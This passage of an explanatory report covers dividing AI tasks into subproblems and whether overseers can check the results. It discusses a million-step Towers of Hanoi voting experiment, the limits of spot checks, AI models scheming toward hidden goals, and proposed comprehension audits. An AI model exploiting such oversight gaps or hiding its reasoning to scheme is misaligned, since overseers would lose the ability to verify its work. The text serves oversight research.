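| Divides them with hints | 65.6% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% |

Without hints, dividing the work more than doubled the chess score but cut the mathematics score by more than three quarters. With hints, the model did better in mathematics than it had alone, so it could evidently solve more of the subproblems than its score of 5.6% suggests. The scores cover only final answers, so an overseer can't tell from them how many wrong results came from correct answers to badly chosen subproblems.

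Dividing a task can also hide work that an overseer might want to check. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a design in which a call for a subproblem returns its answer without the reasoning behind it. An overseer can check that reasoning only if the system stores it separately.

Dividing a task can make a model's stated reasoning more trustworthy. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that when models answered subquestions in separate prompts, their explanations better reflected how they had reached their answers. The method kept only some of the accuracy gained from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so an overseer may have to accept some loss of accuracy to get work that is easier to check.

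### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini complete the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

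Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For every move, the system collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of all the others. It discarded replies that were too long or had the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

If each reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies give the same answer, then a required lead of *k* votes selects the right answer with probability

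> *p*^*k* / [*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*]

If replies are correct 99% of the time (*p* = 99%), taking one reply per move gives almost no chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring the winning move to lead by three votes raises that chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. In the experiment, short replies were wrong about once in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

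The formula assumes that replies are independent, but they were not quite independent. When the researchers allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. Even with the stricter rules, one move took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on any move, more votes would only have made that wrong answer more likely to win.

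Random spot checks could not have shown that the solution was correct. If one move had been wrong, 300 checks would have had about a 0.03% chance of finding it. The voting covered every move, and ordinary code could have checked every move too.

The researchers supplied the strategy and decided that each move would be a separate step. They describe the experiment as testing execution, not the insight needed to find a plan. In early tests on multiplying large numbers, models also proposed ways to divide the problem and voted on them. Meyerson and colleagues call the results promising, but leave open whether all important problems can be divided into such small steps.

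### The dispute over scaling up small checks

Meyerson and colleagues expect extreme division to make AI safer because a model that sees only one small step has less influence, people can audit its work more easily, and smaller models can do most of the steps. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that even if reviewers can't judge every change to a program, they can judge the decisions and contracts that each change must satisfy, because these are short and few.

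For the incident reports, an overseer would check the definition of a stuck valve, the prompt, the grouping rule and the final calculation. These are few enough to check in full, so only the 100,000 answers need random sampling. These checks could catch the mistake about valve types, but only if the overseer realised that the counts had to be divided by the number of valves installed. Ought's judges often missed that kind of gap.

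The sceptics doubt that the remaining judgements will be easy enough. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for checking intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where steps often have verifiable answers. Open-ended work by AI agents often lacks them.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most detailed argument against relying on checks of separate parts. They focus on research meant to establish whether a new AI system is safe. Dividing this work still leaves people with difficult questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

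They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new system is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and would be worthless if it were false. If the researchers still give the theory a 20% chance of being false, the risk is about 10%, a hundred times higher. Reviewers could find each paper sound, with its assumption clearly stated, and still combine the results wrongly.

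Selecting a few key papers for people to examine would make the parts easier to combine, but people would then have to trust whoever selected them. Bowkis and colleagues still think dividing the work is useful when the parts are easier to judge correctly than the whole, though they consider it an open question whether this is true of safety research. They suggest testing methods on problems that experts can judge but other people cannot, and having one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find.

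Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to check whether people understand the work. Independent auditors would choose a contribution to an AI company's research, such as a change to how it trains models. The people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If they could not, they would have to stop development and any release that depended on the contribution until they fixed the problem. A contribution can include hundreds of agent runs, so the audit would cover how the work was divided and combined as well as the separate parts.

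These audits are a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods, such as debate between models, in production. They expect a sample of audits to reveal systematic failures of understanding at modest cost. If people failed to understand 10% of contributions, 30 random audits would have a 96% chance of including at least one such contribution. If they failed to understand 1%, the chance would be 26%.
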